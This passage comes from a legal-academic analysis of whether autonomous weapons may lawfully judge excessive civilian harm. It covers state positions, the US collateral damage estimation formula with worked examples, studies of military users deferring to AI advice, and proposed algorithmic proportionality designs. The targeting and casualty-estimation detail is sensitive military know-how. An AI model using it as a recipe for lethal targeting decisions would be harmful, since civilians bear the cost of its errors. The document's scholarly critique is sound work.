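It follows that no person makes the required determination about the object the weapon strikes, which would make all such weapons illegal already. Lieblich and Benvenisti accept this conclusion. The ICRC does not, and would prohibit unpredictable weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. Sari adds that most states do not accept it either, and that the Group of Governmental Experts' June 2026 draft, which prohibits some systems and regulates others, would make no sense if all of them were already illegal.

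The ICRC can resist the argument at the second and third steps. It treats each attack as beginning when the weapon is activated, and expects the commander to judge every possible strike at that point. A person can judge every member of a group without examining each one. If a commander knows that only enemy warships emit a certain radar signal in a stretch of open sea, that knowledge applies to each ship emitting it there, and the weapon only has to find one. Sari would reply that the weapon still has to match the signal correctly, and that this match is part of the classification the law requires. To answer him, the ICRC has to treat the matching as a technical process that the commander has judged reliable enough. That concedes that a machine may do part of the work of classifying an individual target if a person has judged it reliable, so the ban on delegation is no longer absolute.

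On the ICRC's reading, the proportionality rule leaves less room for activating a weapon that only matches target profiles. A commander at sea may know that no possible strike would harm a civilian. In the sector with two launchers, however, activating the weapon would be unlawful on that reading if the four deaths expected beside the village were excessive. Giving the weapon a limit on civilian harm might solve this, but the commander would then depend on the machine to count the villagers.

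Sari's criticism therefore refutes the claim that a machine may perform no part of any legal determination, but not the narrower view that a person must decide how much harm is excessive, since a commander can do that before the weapon finds a target. Sari also doubts that anyone can complete a proportionality assessment before the weapon has chosen its target, but that objection concerns timing and would apply even if everyone agreed about delegation.

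### Who answers for a wrong strike

Suppose the commander sets a limit of one expected death. The weapon finds the launcher beside the village, fails to detect people sheltering in a cellar, estimates 0.5 expected deaths and fires. Ten villagers die. The table shows how each reading applies to this strike.

| Reading | Who made the assessment | What an investigator would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Lieblich and Benvenisti | Nobody who could lawfully make it | Why anyone activated the weapon |
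| ICRC and Crootof | The commander, before the weapon began its search | Whether the commander had good grounds to think every possible strike would be lawful |
| Sari | The commander and the machine, each in part | Whether a reasonable commander would have relied on this machine to estimate the harm |
| Arendt | The commander, because the limit left the machine no margin | Whether the limit and the grounds for trusting the estimate were reasonable |

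If the instruction had been simply to avoid excessive harm, then on Arendt's reading the assessment would be the machine's, and no person would answer for it. The state would still be responsible, because under Article 91 of the Protocol a party to a conflict answers for all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces, and launching the weapon is such an act. Cottier (2023), in *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)*, a report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, wants unlawful strikes to be traceable to those who designed, made, programmed or deployed the weapon, and ultimately to the state that used it. That state also has a particular duty to test the weapon beforehand.

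Convicting an individual is much harder. Heller explains that a person is criminally responsible if they intentionally use an autonomous weapon to commit a war crime, or activate it knowing that a crime is virtually certain to follow. Under customary law, recklessness is sometimes enough. His example is a weapon that mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. If the officer who activated it didn't know it could make this mistake but the programmer who tested it did, the programmer could be guilty of aiding and abetting. No one is guilty if they were all unaware of the risk. A court also could not convict a commander for failing to punish the machine, because that form of liability requires a crime by a human subordinate. In the village case, the commander would probably have committed no crime unless they knew that the sensors could miss people in cellars.

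Heller answers those who see an accountability gap here by arguing that the same gap already exists when soldiers make the judgement. A soldier who fires a rocket at an ammunition depot, believing that only a few civilians are nearby, commits no crime if dozens more arrive while the rocket is in the air. This is correct as criminal law, but a fault in a program's harm estimate can recur in every weapon that runs it, whereas a soldier's misjudgement usually affects one attack. The law can respond once the fault comes to light, because Heller notes that an operator who keeps using a weapon after it has gone wrong can hardly plead ignorance.

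### Where states stand

States broadly agree that human judgement matters, but not on what the law requires of it. In 2019 the Group of Governmental Experts affirmed that it is "essential" for ensuring that the use of autonomous weapons complies with the law. In October 2022 a group of 70 states, including the United States and the United Kingdom, stressed the need for people to exert "appropriate control, judgment and involvement". Cottier's draft resolution goes further on proportionality, stating that humans must "endorse" the weighing of civilian casualties against military advantage. Even that wording would allow a machine to propose an answer and a person to approve it.

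Sub-paragraph 12A of the Group's draft of 5 June 2026 is the clause closest to the dispute. It would require states to operate autonomous weapons under a responsible chain of command, "including ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". According to Sari, these words may require a person to make the legal assessment, which would exclude machine reasoning, or may require only that a person be answerable for it while a machine does some or all of the work. The Chair's commentary does not resolve the ambiguity. Paragraph 12 of the same draft calls for human judgement and control but adds that this does not imply constant direct control, and paragraph 18 rules out transferring responsibility to machines.

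The record of the talks gives little support to the idea that existing law contains a general requirement of human control. The Chair described human judgement and control as necessary to ensure that these weapons comply with the law, rather than as an obligation under existing humanitarian law. Several delegations objected that the notion was vague and did not clearly reflect a rule of law. A negotiator who wants to reserve the excessiveness judgement to people would be safer asking for a clause to that effect than relying on 12A. The June wording shows only what delegations were negotiating, so a legal adviser should take the agreed clause from the report adopted in September.

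American policy does not settle the issue either. Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" does not specify which judgements a person must make, or when. The directive also provides for autonomous weapons, so it cannot require a fresh human judgement for every strike. An approval given before launch could satisfy it. It is less clear whether a machine's own judgement of whether civilian harm would be excessive could do so, because "appropriate" might require a great deal of human judgement where many civilians are at risk.

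In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide what should follow the Group's report. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The convention works by consensus, however, and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to agree on a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition. On 21 November the conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, according to a Guardian report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Experts have two years to draft the text, according to The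 Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). Any one of the convention's 128 parties can block a clause that reserves the judgement to people, or one that expressly lets machines make it.

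## Estimating civilian harm and military advantage by machine

Both proposals require the weapon to estimate civilian harm, and machine reasoning also requires it to value the target. Militaries have a written method for estimating civilian harm, with tables and a formula that software can run, but they have no comparable formula for military advantage.

### The American procedure

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff (2015) set out the American method for harm estimates in an instruction that the Pentagon later released. According to Defense Daily, commands now use a classified successor. The 2015 version rests on five questions that someone must answer before an attack:

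1. Has anyone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Would a different weapon or method spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack cause?
5. Would the harm be excessive, and does a higher commander have to decide?

The calculations serve the second, third and fourth questions. The fifth contains the excessiveness judgement, and the formula does not answer it.

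Analysts begin by drawing a circle around the target. Its radius covers the reach of the blast and fragments plus an allowance for error, because the weapon may miss its aimpoint and the target may not be exactly at its recorded coordinates. Analysts combine these two errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. If 90 per cent of weapons land within 6 metres of the aimpoint and 90 per cent of targets lie within 8 metres of their recorded position, the total error is √(6² + 8²) = 10 metres.

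If the circle contains nothing civilian, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise the analysts move up a level, where they use more specific data and place tighter restrictions on the attack.

| Level | What the analysts do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Make an initial check that covers any conventional weapon |
| 2 | Repeat the check with figures for guided weapons |
| 3 | Use figures for the particular warhead and fuze |
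| 4 | Allow for the type of building nearby, usually with a fuze that bursts the warhead underground or inside the target |
| 5 | Estimate the number of casualties |

A "low" result does not rule out risk. At the first three levels, the edge of the circle is the distance at which an unprotected person standing in the open has a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. Someone just outside it may face a 9 per cent risk and not be counted in the estimate.

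### Where 0.1 and 4 expected deaths come from

At level 5, analysts apply this formula to each building or open area that the weapon would affect:

casualties = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

For guided weapons, the casualty factor is 1.0 for people outdoors anywhere in the circle and for people in buildings in its inner half. It is 0.25 for people in buildings that only the outer half reaches. Each regional command supplies its own population densities for places such as houses, schools and shops, with separate figures for day, night and special occasions such as religious holidays.

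The formula can reproduce the figures for the two launchers. Suppose that five single-storey houses stand near the launcher beside the village, each with 1,000 square feet of floor and two people inside. One house is in the inner half of the circle and four are in the outer half:

- near house: 1 × 2 × 1.0 = 2
- four farther houses: 4 × 2 × 0.25 = 2

The total is 4 casualties. If nobody knows which villagers are in which house, each of the ten has a one-in-five chance of being in the near one. Each person's risk is (0.2 × 1.0) + (0.8 × 0.25) = 0.4, the 40 per cent in the example. The formula counts the wounded as well as the dead, so treating the result as 4 deaths assumes that every casualty dies.

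For the launcher in open country, suppose one farmer spends a tenth of the day inside the circle. The factor outdoors is 1.0, so the expected number of deaths is 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.1. The official worksheet rounds totals up to the next whole number, so an analyst following it would report 1. If the analyst regards the farmer as a passer-by whose movements nobody can predict, the procedure leaves the farmer out and the total is 0. Whoever sets a harm limit for a machine therefore also has to decide whether to round up and whether to count such passers-by, because a limit of 0.5 would permit the strike if the estimate is 0 or 0.1 but forbid it if the estimate is 1.

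### Why many authors think a machine can do this

Militaries already use software to estimate harm by predicting what an explosion will do to the things around it. Zając describes this as physics rather than ethics. Even authors sceptical of autonomous weapons, such as Amoroso, accept that a machine could make the basic version of this prediction correctly. Engineers can check such predictions against test explosions.

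A computer can easily do the arithmetic, but in the American procedure people supply many of the inputs. They decide whether a shack is habitable, classify the building next to the target and replace a standard population density with current intelligence when they have it. An autonomous weapon would have to make these judgements with its own sensors or rely on data loaded before launch. The Joint Chiefs allow aircrew and forward observers to make quick verbal estimates when time is short, but call this a degraded, riskier form of the procedure. A loitering weapon that has just found a launcher is in much the same position, because it too has little time to make an estimate.

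### How the estimate goes wrong

The formula does not account for the most common cause of civilian harm, which is misidentifying the target. The Joint Chiefs note in their instruction that, according to feedback from operations, most incidents happen this way. If a supposed launcher is actually a lorry carrying farm workers, the estimate for the nearby houses may be perfect and still leave out every death.

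Population figures also go out of date. The density tables describe how people normally use a type of building, and war changes that. If displaced families triple the number of people in each house, the true figure for the village rises from 4 to 12, while the figure in the table remains 4. If everyone has fled, the true figure is 0. The Joint Chiefs call estimates "perishable" and let analysts substitute observations of local routines, but the refined estimate is valid only while those observations stay current. A weapon launched with yesterday's figures has no analyst to update them, so it would have to observe the area itself.

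A weapon that counts people with a camera has particular difficulty with those indoors. If ten villagers are present and it counts only the two in a yard, its estimate omits the other eight. A cautious designer would keep the table's figure as a minimum unless good evidence showed that the houses were empty. The effect on people indoors is also uncertain. The procedure assumes that collapsing walls and debris cause most indoor casualties, but the Joint Chiefs concede that nobody has properly characterised the debris thrown out by blast, which has proved a significant hazard in operations.

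The procedure does not count secondary explosions, such as those of stored ammunition or fuel, because analysts cannot predict them consistently. An air-defence launcher carries missiles full of propellant and explosive, so leaving them out could greatly understate the harm. The standard radii also assume rolling ground and soft soil, and the Joint Chiefs warn that the effects can reach significantly farther on flat, open terrain. A strike on a launcher in open country may therefore endanger a wider area than the tables indicate.

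### Delayed effects

Suppose a power line runs past the launcher in open country and supplies a hospital 20 kilometres away. Twenty patients there depend on ventilators, and the hospital has generator fuel for one day. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the strike cuts the power for longer than that, and half of those patients would then die, the strike adds 20 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 3 expected deaths. The total for this launcher rises from 0.1 to 3.1, not far below the figure for the village.

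The American formula would miss all three because it multiplies floor area near the explosion by population density, with no term for patients in a distant hospital. The Joint Chiefs count power lines that serve civilians as civilian objects, but if an attack cannot avoid damaging one and nothing else civilian is at risk, the final grade is still "low". Analysts can add separate forecasts for hazards such as flooding or a chemical plume, so the method could include indirect harm if someone modelled it.

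Zając thinks that delayed effects are manageable for autonomous weapons because power stations and waterworks seldom move, so staff could load their locations into the weapon's memory along with restrictions on striking near them. He also suggests a stricter rule, under which the weapon treats any damage to critical infrastructure as disproportionate. That rule would work as a prohibition, but it would also protect any launcher parked beside a power line. It would not estimate civilian deaths, because these depend on how much generator fuel a hospital has and how fast a crew can repair the line, both of which change much faster than the location of a power station.

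### Checking the estimates against real casualties

According to Defense Daily, the Pentagon says that its process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes. In their 2015 instruction, the Joint Chiefs give no figures for how often estimates matched the casualties that investigators later found. They caution commanders not to treat the estimates as "ground truth" and insist that nobody present a level 5 estimate as a precise casualty count.

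A reviewer needs a long series of strikes to judge whether the estimates are good, since an estimate of four deaths from one strike is compatible with both zero and ten actual deaths. If 100 strikes each carry an independent 10 per cent risk of killing one person, about ten people should die, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. If investigators found 25 deaths, the estimates would almost certainly be too low. A speaker quoted in Defense Daily argues that correcting the model could give commanders more freedom of action where it exaggerates civilian casualties, and could remedy the error where it systematically understates them.

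An autonomous weapon would need a series made up of its own estimates. A good record among trained analysts with current imagery is little evidence of how accurate a machine's estimates will be when it has to recognise the houses itself.

### Why military advantage has no unit

Analysts can at least count civilian harm in people and buildings. According to the ICRC commentary that Zając quotes, military advantage can consist only in gaining ground and in destroying or weakening the enemy's forces. These two forms of advantage share no common unit. A commander may know that taking a hill and destroying three tanks are both worthwhile without being able to express one in terms of the other, and can seldom say how many lives either would save. The value of ground also varies, since a small crossroads may be worth more than a large stretch of desert.

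A chess program can score a position because the rules and the aim of the game never change. In 2023, Zając imagined a future "AlphaGoWar" that would score military decisions in the same way, but he thought it might be undesirable and did not expect it in the period he was discussing. AI has improved enormously since then, but even a much better program would need the commander's plan, because a target's value depends on it. If an offensive moves from the northern road to the southern one, a launcher covering the northern road loses most of its value as a target.

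A target's military value can also change quickly. A railway that supplies the enemy will probably matter as much tomorrow as today, but a building that anchors a defensive line may lose its importance within an hour. A sensor above the building would not detect this change, because the building would look the same.

How much a target matters also depends on the rank of the person judging it. A platoon under fire wants to destroy a tank because it is about to kill them. Headquarters may want it destroyed because it blocks a brigade's advance, or may not care about it. Zając cites the legal scholar Maziar Homayounnejad, who argues that junior soldiers should not usually halt a planned attack on their own initiative, because nobody has briefed them on how the target fits into the larger operation. Only extreme harm to civilians would justify halting the attack.

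A weapon circling over a sector has about as much information about the wider war as a platoon does. Headquarters could send it an updated military value for each type of target, which takes little bandwidth, but then people rather than the machine would be setting those values.

### Judging an attack "as a whole"

States disagree about whether to assess military advantage strike by strike or across a whole attack, and the choice affects what a machine would need to know. Suppose an attacker sends ten weapons against ten launchers to open a route for bombers, and the route becomes safe once eight launchers are gone. Assessed individually, the first seven strikes achieve very little and the eighth achieves nearly everything. It would be odd to conclude that the eighth strike could justify several civilian deaths and the first could justify none. The ICRC commentary avoids this result by holding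 that a concerted attack in many places "can only be judged in its entirety".

The opposing worry is that a large total can conceal one bad strike. If nine of the strikes harm nobody and the tenth kills 20 villagers, the average is only two deaths per launcher. But the first eight strikes had already opened the route, so those 20 people died for almost no additional advantage. Assessing the attack as a whole does not excuse the tenth strike, because the attacker must still take feasible precautions to minimise harm, including cancelling unnecessary strikes.

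A machine could handle this example only if it had the plan and a count of the other weapons that had succeeded. Without a data link, it would have to treat its own launcher either as essential, which would permit too much harm, or as superfluous, in which case it might never fire.

### Boothby's generic advantage

William Boothby argues that some of these difficulties can be avoided because the "generic military advantage" of attacking the kind of object the software is designed to identify may be known in advance. Destroying a launcher, for example, weakens the enemy whatever the circumstances. Zając adopts this idea and would have the machine ignore any additional advantage from the particular situation. The machine would therefore undervalue a launcher that was blocking an offensive, and would accept less civilian harm in attacking it than a well-informed commander might.

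Marcus Wagner objects that nobody can determine beforehand how much military advantage destroying a radar installation will bring at a particular moment. Zając replies that this may be true months ahead but not hours ahead, since otherwise no one could lawfully fire artillery or torpedoes, which also take time to arrive. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a shell lands within minutes and usually on a place someone has chosen, whereas a loitering weapon may strike hours later at an object nobody had found before launch.

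Treating the generic value as a minimum is also difficult. Zając himself lists cases where an object is worth less, such as a vehicle abandoned by its crew or a force about to surrender, and he thinks machines are likely to mistake broken-down equipment for working equipment. If three in ten objects matching the target profile are wrecks with no military value, the expected advantage of striking one is only seven tenths of the value of a working launcher. A commander can apply this discount without putting a number on the launcher's value, but needs to know how often the weapon makes the mistake. Boothby's claim is therefore most plausible for expensive equipment that the enemy is actively using, and less plausible for objects whose importance depends on their location, such as bridges and buildings.

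### Systems that advise people

Decision-support systems give their estimates to a person, who then decides whether to attack. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the American Maven Smart System, which uses computer vision and other machine learning to help identify targets. A US Army unit of 20 people using the system matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. US Central Command reportedly used the system extensively in the war against Iran to bring information to senior commanders within minutes instead of hours or days.

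Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, doubts that the excessiveness judgement remains intact in this arrangement, although a person still makes it and the objections to machine reasoning therefore seem not to apply. Dorsey accepts that these systems can help to protect civilians, but warns that they may reduce proportionality to "mere numerical computations". The software presents its estimate as a number that is easy to compare with a permitted maximum, and the speed of the process leaves little time for anything else. The commander may then approve an unlawful strike because the estimate is within that maximum.

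Official doctrine gives this argument some support. The Joint Chiefs describe the harm estimate as only one input to the commander's decision, and the French military's joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), presents its method as a decision aid rather than a restrictive framework. Yet under the American procedure, an estimate at or below the applicable limit counts as "low". If it is higher, the decision normally goes up the chain of command. A busy officer could easily take "low" to mean "lawful". But without an estimate, a commander would still have to guess how many people a bomb might kill, and nobody could check the guess afterwards. Dorsey's concern is more persuasive as a warning about how officers use estimates than as a reason to withhold them.

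### Do military users defer to the machine?

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was correct. They attributed it to either an AI or a human analyst, and described the source as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries, aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

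The cadets changed their answers slightly more than half as often as the public. The rates are 6.5 and 11.6 per cent in the paper's text, but 14 and 23 per cent in its tables. Cadets responded almost equally to AI and human advice, but switched more often when the source was supposedly well tested (8.5 per cent) than when it was not (4.6 per cent). Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust and tentatively link it to military education.

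That reading warrants caution. The cadets were right in 77 per cent of practice rounds and the public in 52 per cent, barely better than guessing, so the cadets had less reason to change their minds. The description of the source was also unrelated to the accuracy of its advice, so the cadets were trusting a label that a manufacturer can easily supply.

Deference looks more worrying in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, which reports two experiments with simulated threats. Participants judged whether a target was an enemy or a civilian ally, then heard a robot's random opinion. This advice reduced their accuracy by about 20 per cent. They were more willing to reverse a judgement of "enemy" than one of "civilian", so bad advice was more likely to make them wrongly hold fire than wrongly shoot.

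Both these studies concern identification, which has a right answer. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, came closer to proportionality by asking 62 US military cadets to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. The cadets had worked for three months in a command simulation, 41 with a humanoid robot as adviser and 21 with a person. They then chose among five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers (6 million deaths in total) to sacrificing all the civilians (4 million).

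The adviser first recommended minimising total deaths, and 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. The robot was about as persuasive as the human (20 of 41 cadets changed their answer, compared with 10 of 21), although some cadets advised by the robot wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals. The adviser then recommended the opposite, minimising civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed their answer again. Every cadet received the recommendations in the same order and there was no group without advice, so some of the changes may reflect second thoughts rather than deference. The scenario also involved weighing only lives, with no military objective to value.

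People can also err by ignoring the machine. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. But better software does not necessarily make people better at catching its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more errors of over-reliance when automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a harm-estimation program is right 99 times in a row, an officer may not check whether its hundredth estimate has missed people, such as those sheltering in a cellar.

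Tossell and colleagues recommend that advisory systems present competing values together instead of emphasizing one at a time. For a strike on the launcher beside the village, the screen might show the estimate of 4, the age of the population data, the result if the houses hold three times as many people, and what the attacker would lose by waiting an hour.

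## Designs for a machine that judges excessiveness

A screen that sets out competing values still leaves an officer to weigh them. A machine that judges excessiveness itself has to turn a harm estimate and a value for the target into a verdict. The simplest way to do this is a weighted sum:

score = value of the target − (weight of one civilian death × expected deaths)

The machine may strike if the score is zero or more. Suppose that one civilian death has a weight of 1, so that the target's value is also expressed in deaths. The launcher beside the village, where a strike would cause 4 expected deaths, then gives:

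- launcher valued at 3 deaths: 3 − 4 = −1, so the strike is barred
- launcher valued at 5 deaths: 5 − 4 = 1, so the strike is allowed

The harm estimate is the same in both lines, so the verdict depends on the value that someone gave the launcher. Changing the weight of a death can also change the verdict. If each death counts as 1.5, even the launcher valued at 5 may not be attacked, because 5 − 6 = −1. Only the ratio between the target's value and the weight of a death matters, so a designer has to find one number for each type of target. The designs below get that number from very different sources.

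### Arkin's ethical governor

In 2009 Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology described a prototype they called an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The prototype sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. Its inputs are the proposed attack, the sensors' identification of the target and how certain that identification is, and a set of written constraints. The constraints include prohibitions, such as a ban on attacking near a cultural landmark, and obligations from the rules of engagement, such as an order to attack enemy convoys.

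The governor works through these steps:

1. It turns the sensor and mission data into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone".
2. It blocks the attack if the identification is not certain enough.
3. It blocks the attack if any prohibition applies.
4. It blocks the attack unless at least one obligation requires it.
5. It takes the most effective weapon and searches for the release position that would cause the least damage.
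6. It looks up in a table whether that damage is acceptable. If so, it permits the attack. If not, it tries a less effective weapon, and blocks the attack when no weapons are left.

The table relates the military necessity of attacking the target to the harm allowed. Arkin and his colleagues described its values as purely hypothetical.

| Military necessity | Greatest incidental harm permitted |
|---|---|
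| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

In one test on a simulated drone, the governor blocked an attack on enemy soldiers at a funeral because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy was near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor allowed a strike with a 500-pound bomb after finding a release position that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

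The governor cannot decide whether to allow a strike on the launcher beside the village until someone decides whether 4 expected deaths are "low" or "medium". If the launcher has a necessity rating of 2, the governor allows the strike when the deaths are "low" and blocks it when they are "medium". The necessity rating is just as imprecise. Arkin and his colleagues describe the necessity of attacking targets in the convoy test as relatively low in one passage and moderate in another, which could correspond to different rows of the table. Level 5 permits every category of harm, so the most important targets have no proportionality limit unless the designer caps the "high" category.

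A legal adviser should also look closely at the last step, because the governor stops at the first acceptable weapon without comparing it with the others. In the prototype's invented figures, the bomb had a 90 per cent chance of stopping a small convoy and could harm civilians within 2,000 feet. A Hellfire missile had a 20 per cent chance and could harm civilians within 20 feet. The governor tried the bomb first and stopped there because the damage was acceptable. The drone also carried four Hellfires, which together would have had a 59 per cent chance if each shot were independent (1 − 0.8⁴). Attackers must take feasible precautions to minimise harm, so someone ought to ask whether 59 per cent was high enough to use the missiles instead and spare the people in the taxi.

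The governor does very little judging itself. The designer decides how much harm each level of necessity can justify, whoever plans the mission rates the targets, and the machine looks up the answer. This is closer to advance approval than to machine reasoning, although people often cite the governor as an example of machine ethics.

### Written legal tests with learned scores

In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers (2022) proposed a system that combines written rules with machine learning. They based it on the targeting cycle that NATO commanders follow, and described its structure but did not build it.

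The learned part lists the available attacks, predicts the possible results of each and gives every result a score for military advantage and for incidental harm. It then averages the scores, weighting each result by its probability. The written part applies the legal tests to those averages. An attack passes the proportionality test if:

incidental harm ÷ military advantage ≤ *p*

This test is another form of the weighted sum, and *p* is the threshold above which harm becomes excessive. If *p* is 1 and the village launcher has an advantage score of 3, the ratio is 4 ÷ 3, or about 1.33, and the attack is illegal. With an advantage score of 5, the ratio is 0.8 and the attack is legal.

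Human annotators score possible results of attacks by how far each serves a value, such as military advantage or civilian life. A regression program then learns to predict scores for results that nobody has scored. If one annotator gives the destruction of a launcher 3 and another gives it 5, an ordinary regression will tend towards the average, 4. The ratio for the village is then exactly 1 and the attack passes, although a score of 3 would have barred it. Kwik and colleagues give no method for setting *p*.

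They defend this division of labour by arguing that the law requires transparent legal tests but sets no rigid standard for how commanders value advantage and harm. In their view, opaque neural networks can therefore supply the values as long as the tests are explicit. This offers limited reassurance, because the opaque networks make the choice between 3 and 5. An investigator could see that the machine divided 4 by 5 without learning why it had scored the launcher at 5.

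Explicit tests make mistakes easier to find, and the fuller version by Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, contains two. It replaces the harm score with a civilian welfare score, which falls as harm rises, and passes an attack if its military advantage is no more than *p* times the welfare score. As printed, this condition is reversed. If *p* times the welfare score is 4, a launcher with a military advantage of 3 passes and one with an advantage of 5 fails, although the harm is identical. The other mistake is that the test for choosing between targets of similar advantage compares only those with exactly equal scores, so it would ignore a safer target scored at 4.99 when the alternative scored 5. Both mistakes are easy to correct, but a similar one inside a neural network could go unnoticed for years.

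Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating harm and advantage is harder and more controversial than comparing them. A commander could do the evaluation, or the system could do it using formulas or annotated examples. They suggest collecting the examples through something like an online democratic deliberation, so members of the public might help decide the military value of a launcher. They describe human influence over an automated evaluation as "indirect" and leave open whether it amounts to human control.

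Related work centres on the same comparison. The Asser Institute's *New Working Paper on Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under IHL* (2022) presents a weighting model by Zurek, van Engers and two colleagues, intended for systems that advise people. *Values, Proportionality, and Uncertainty in Military Autonomous Devices* also treats the proportionality test as a comparison of two values.

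### Learning from commanders' decisions

A machine could also learn to imitate commanders' proportionality judgements. It would train on records of past proposed strikes, each giving the target, the circumstances, the harm estimate and whether the commander approved. The program would fit a rule that reproduces those decisions and apply it to new cases. Nobody would have to write down a launcher's military value, because it would be implicit in what commanders had approved and refused.

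This works well only if the records include cases close to the limit. Suppose commanders approved launcher strikes at 1 expected death or fewer and refused them at 9 or more, with no cases in between. Any limit between 1 and 9 fits the whole record. Whether the villagers are put at risk can then depend on a choice that looks purely technical, the scale on which an engineer records deaths. A common technique puts the limit halfway between the nearest approved and refused cases. On an ordinary scale that is 5, so the village strike is allowed. If the scale is logarithmic, the step from 1 to 3 is as large as the step from 3 to 9, so the limit is 3 and the strike is barred.

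The cases people agree on tend to lie at the extremes. Winter (2018), in *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law*, quotes the legal scholar Michael Schmitt, who expects broad consensus at either end of the spectrum and difficulty towards the centre. Michael Newton and Larry May are more optimistic, and argue that generations of repeated use have given proportionality a fixed core. They may well be right, but a machine needs cases from the disputed middle. Collecting more decisions would help to fill the gap, though commanders may reach opposite answers on the same facts in these cases. The program would then learn the average or the majority view, and neither is the same as the judgement of a reasonable commander, which is the legal standard.

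Zurek and colleagues think a framework of relevant factors might make it possible to infer from many cases how much weight commanders give each factor. Commanders probably could not state these weights themselves. Few could explain how much each additional staff officer killed, or each additional waiter injured, had counted in a decision to bomb a hotel where the enemy high command was meeting. Zurek and colleagues recognise that the weights vary with the person, the circumstances and the culture. Some of the strikes that commanders approved may also have been unlawful, and if commanders overrated the advantage of their own plans, a machine trained on their approvals will learn to overrate it too.

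Researchers can avoid the shortage by inventing cases. *Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (Maathuis, 2026) describes two programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries answers and adjusts them according to rewards. The programs received the severity of injuries, the deaths, the damage to objects and the military advantage, and classified the outcomes as proportional or disproportional. Only one program counted psychological harm. *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations based on SARSA and PPO Models* (Maathuis, 2026) applies other reinforcement-learning methods to the problem and reports high accuracy, with the aim of supporting operational decisions in real time.

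High accuracy on invented cases is weak evidence of good judgement. Someone must decide which outcomes are proportional before the program can be rewarded for a correct answer, so the program learns to reproduce a rule that its designer supplied. The designer's choice of which version of the rule to use also determines whether the program counts villagers who are terrified but uninjured as harmed.

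*Hybrid AI Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* combines a neural network with fuzzy logic to estimate harm and advantage and propose a verdict. Fuzzy logic lets a statement such as "the damage is severe" be partly true, which avoids the sharp cutoffs between Arkin's categories. Four expected deaths might be 0.6 "medium" and 0.4 "high", for instance, but someone still has to choose those proportions and decide what follows from them.

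A modelling choice can also distort the value assigned to military advantage. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulated an hour of planning in which a human operator and an AI agent together compared the advantage of suppressing an air-defence network without firing at it with the harm from civilian fibre-optic outages. In the model, military advantage depended partly on authority and fell sharply below zero. This is hard to reconcile with the legal meaning of military advantage, because suppressing a network does not become less useful to an attacker when the planners' authority changes.

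### A utilitarian calculation

Winter would take the method from Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who held that an action is right if it produces more happiness than unhappiness. On this view, the proportionality rule is already a utilitarian principle, with military gain in place of happiness and incidental harm in place of unhappiness. The designers would list every relevant gain and harm, express them all in the same unit and program the weapon to attack only if the gains exceed the harms.

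Following Newton and May, Winter would use lives as the common unit, counting harm as lives lost and injuries inflicted, and military gain as lives saved and injuries prevented. For finer comparisons, such as one death against a dozen serious injuries, he turns to Bentham's seven measures of a pleasure or pain, which include intensity, duration, certainty and the number of people affected. He does not specify the final algorithm.

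Suppose the launcher has a 10 per cent chance of killing the two crew members of each aircraft that flies past, or 0.2 expected deaths per flight. If the commander plans 15 flights, destroying the launcher saves an expected 3 lives and the village strike is barred. The strike is allowed if the commander plans 25 flights, because the expected saving rises to 5 lives. The value now comes from a flight plan, so it can at least be checked. But the calculation leaves out whether the aircraft could take another route, and the value of what the flights are meant to achieve.

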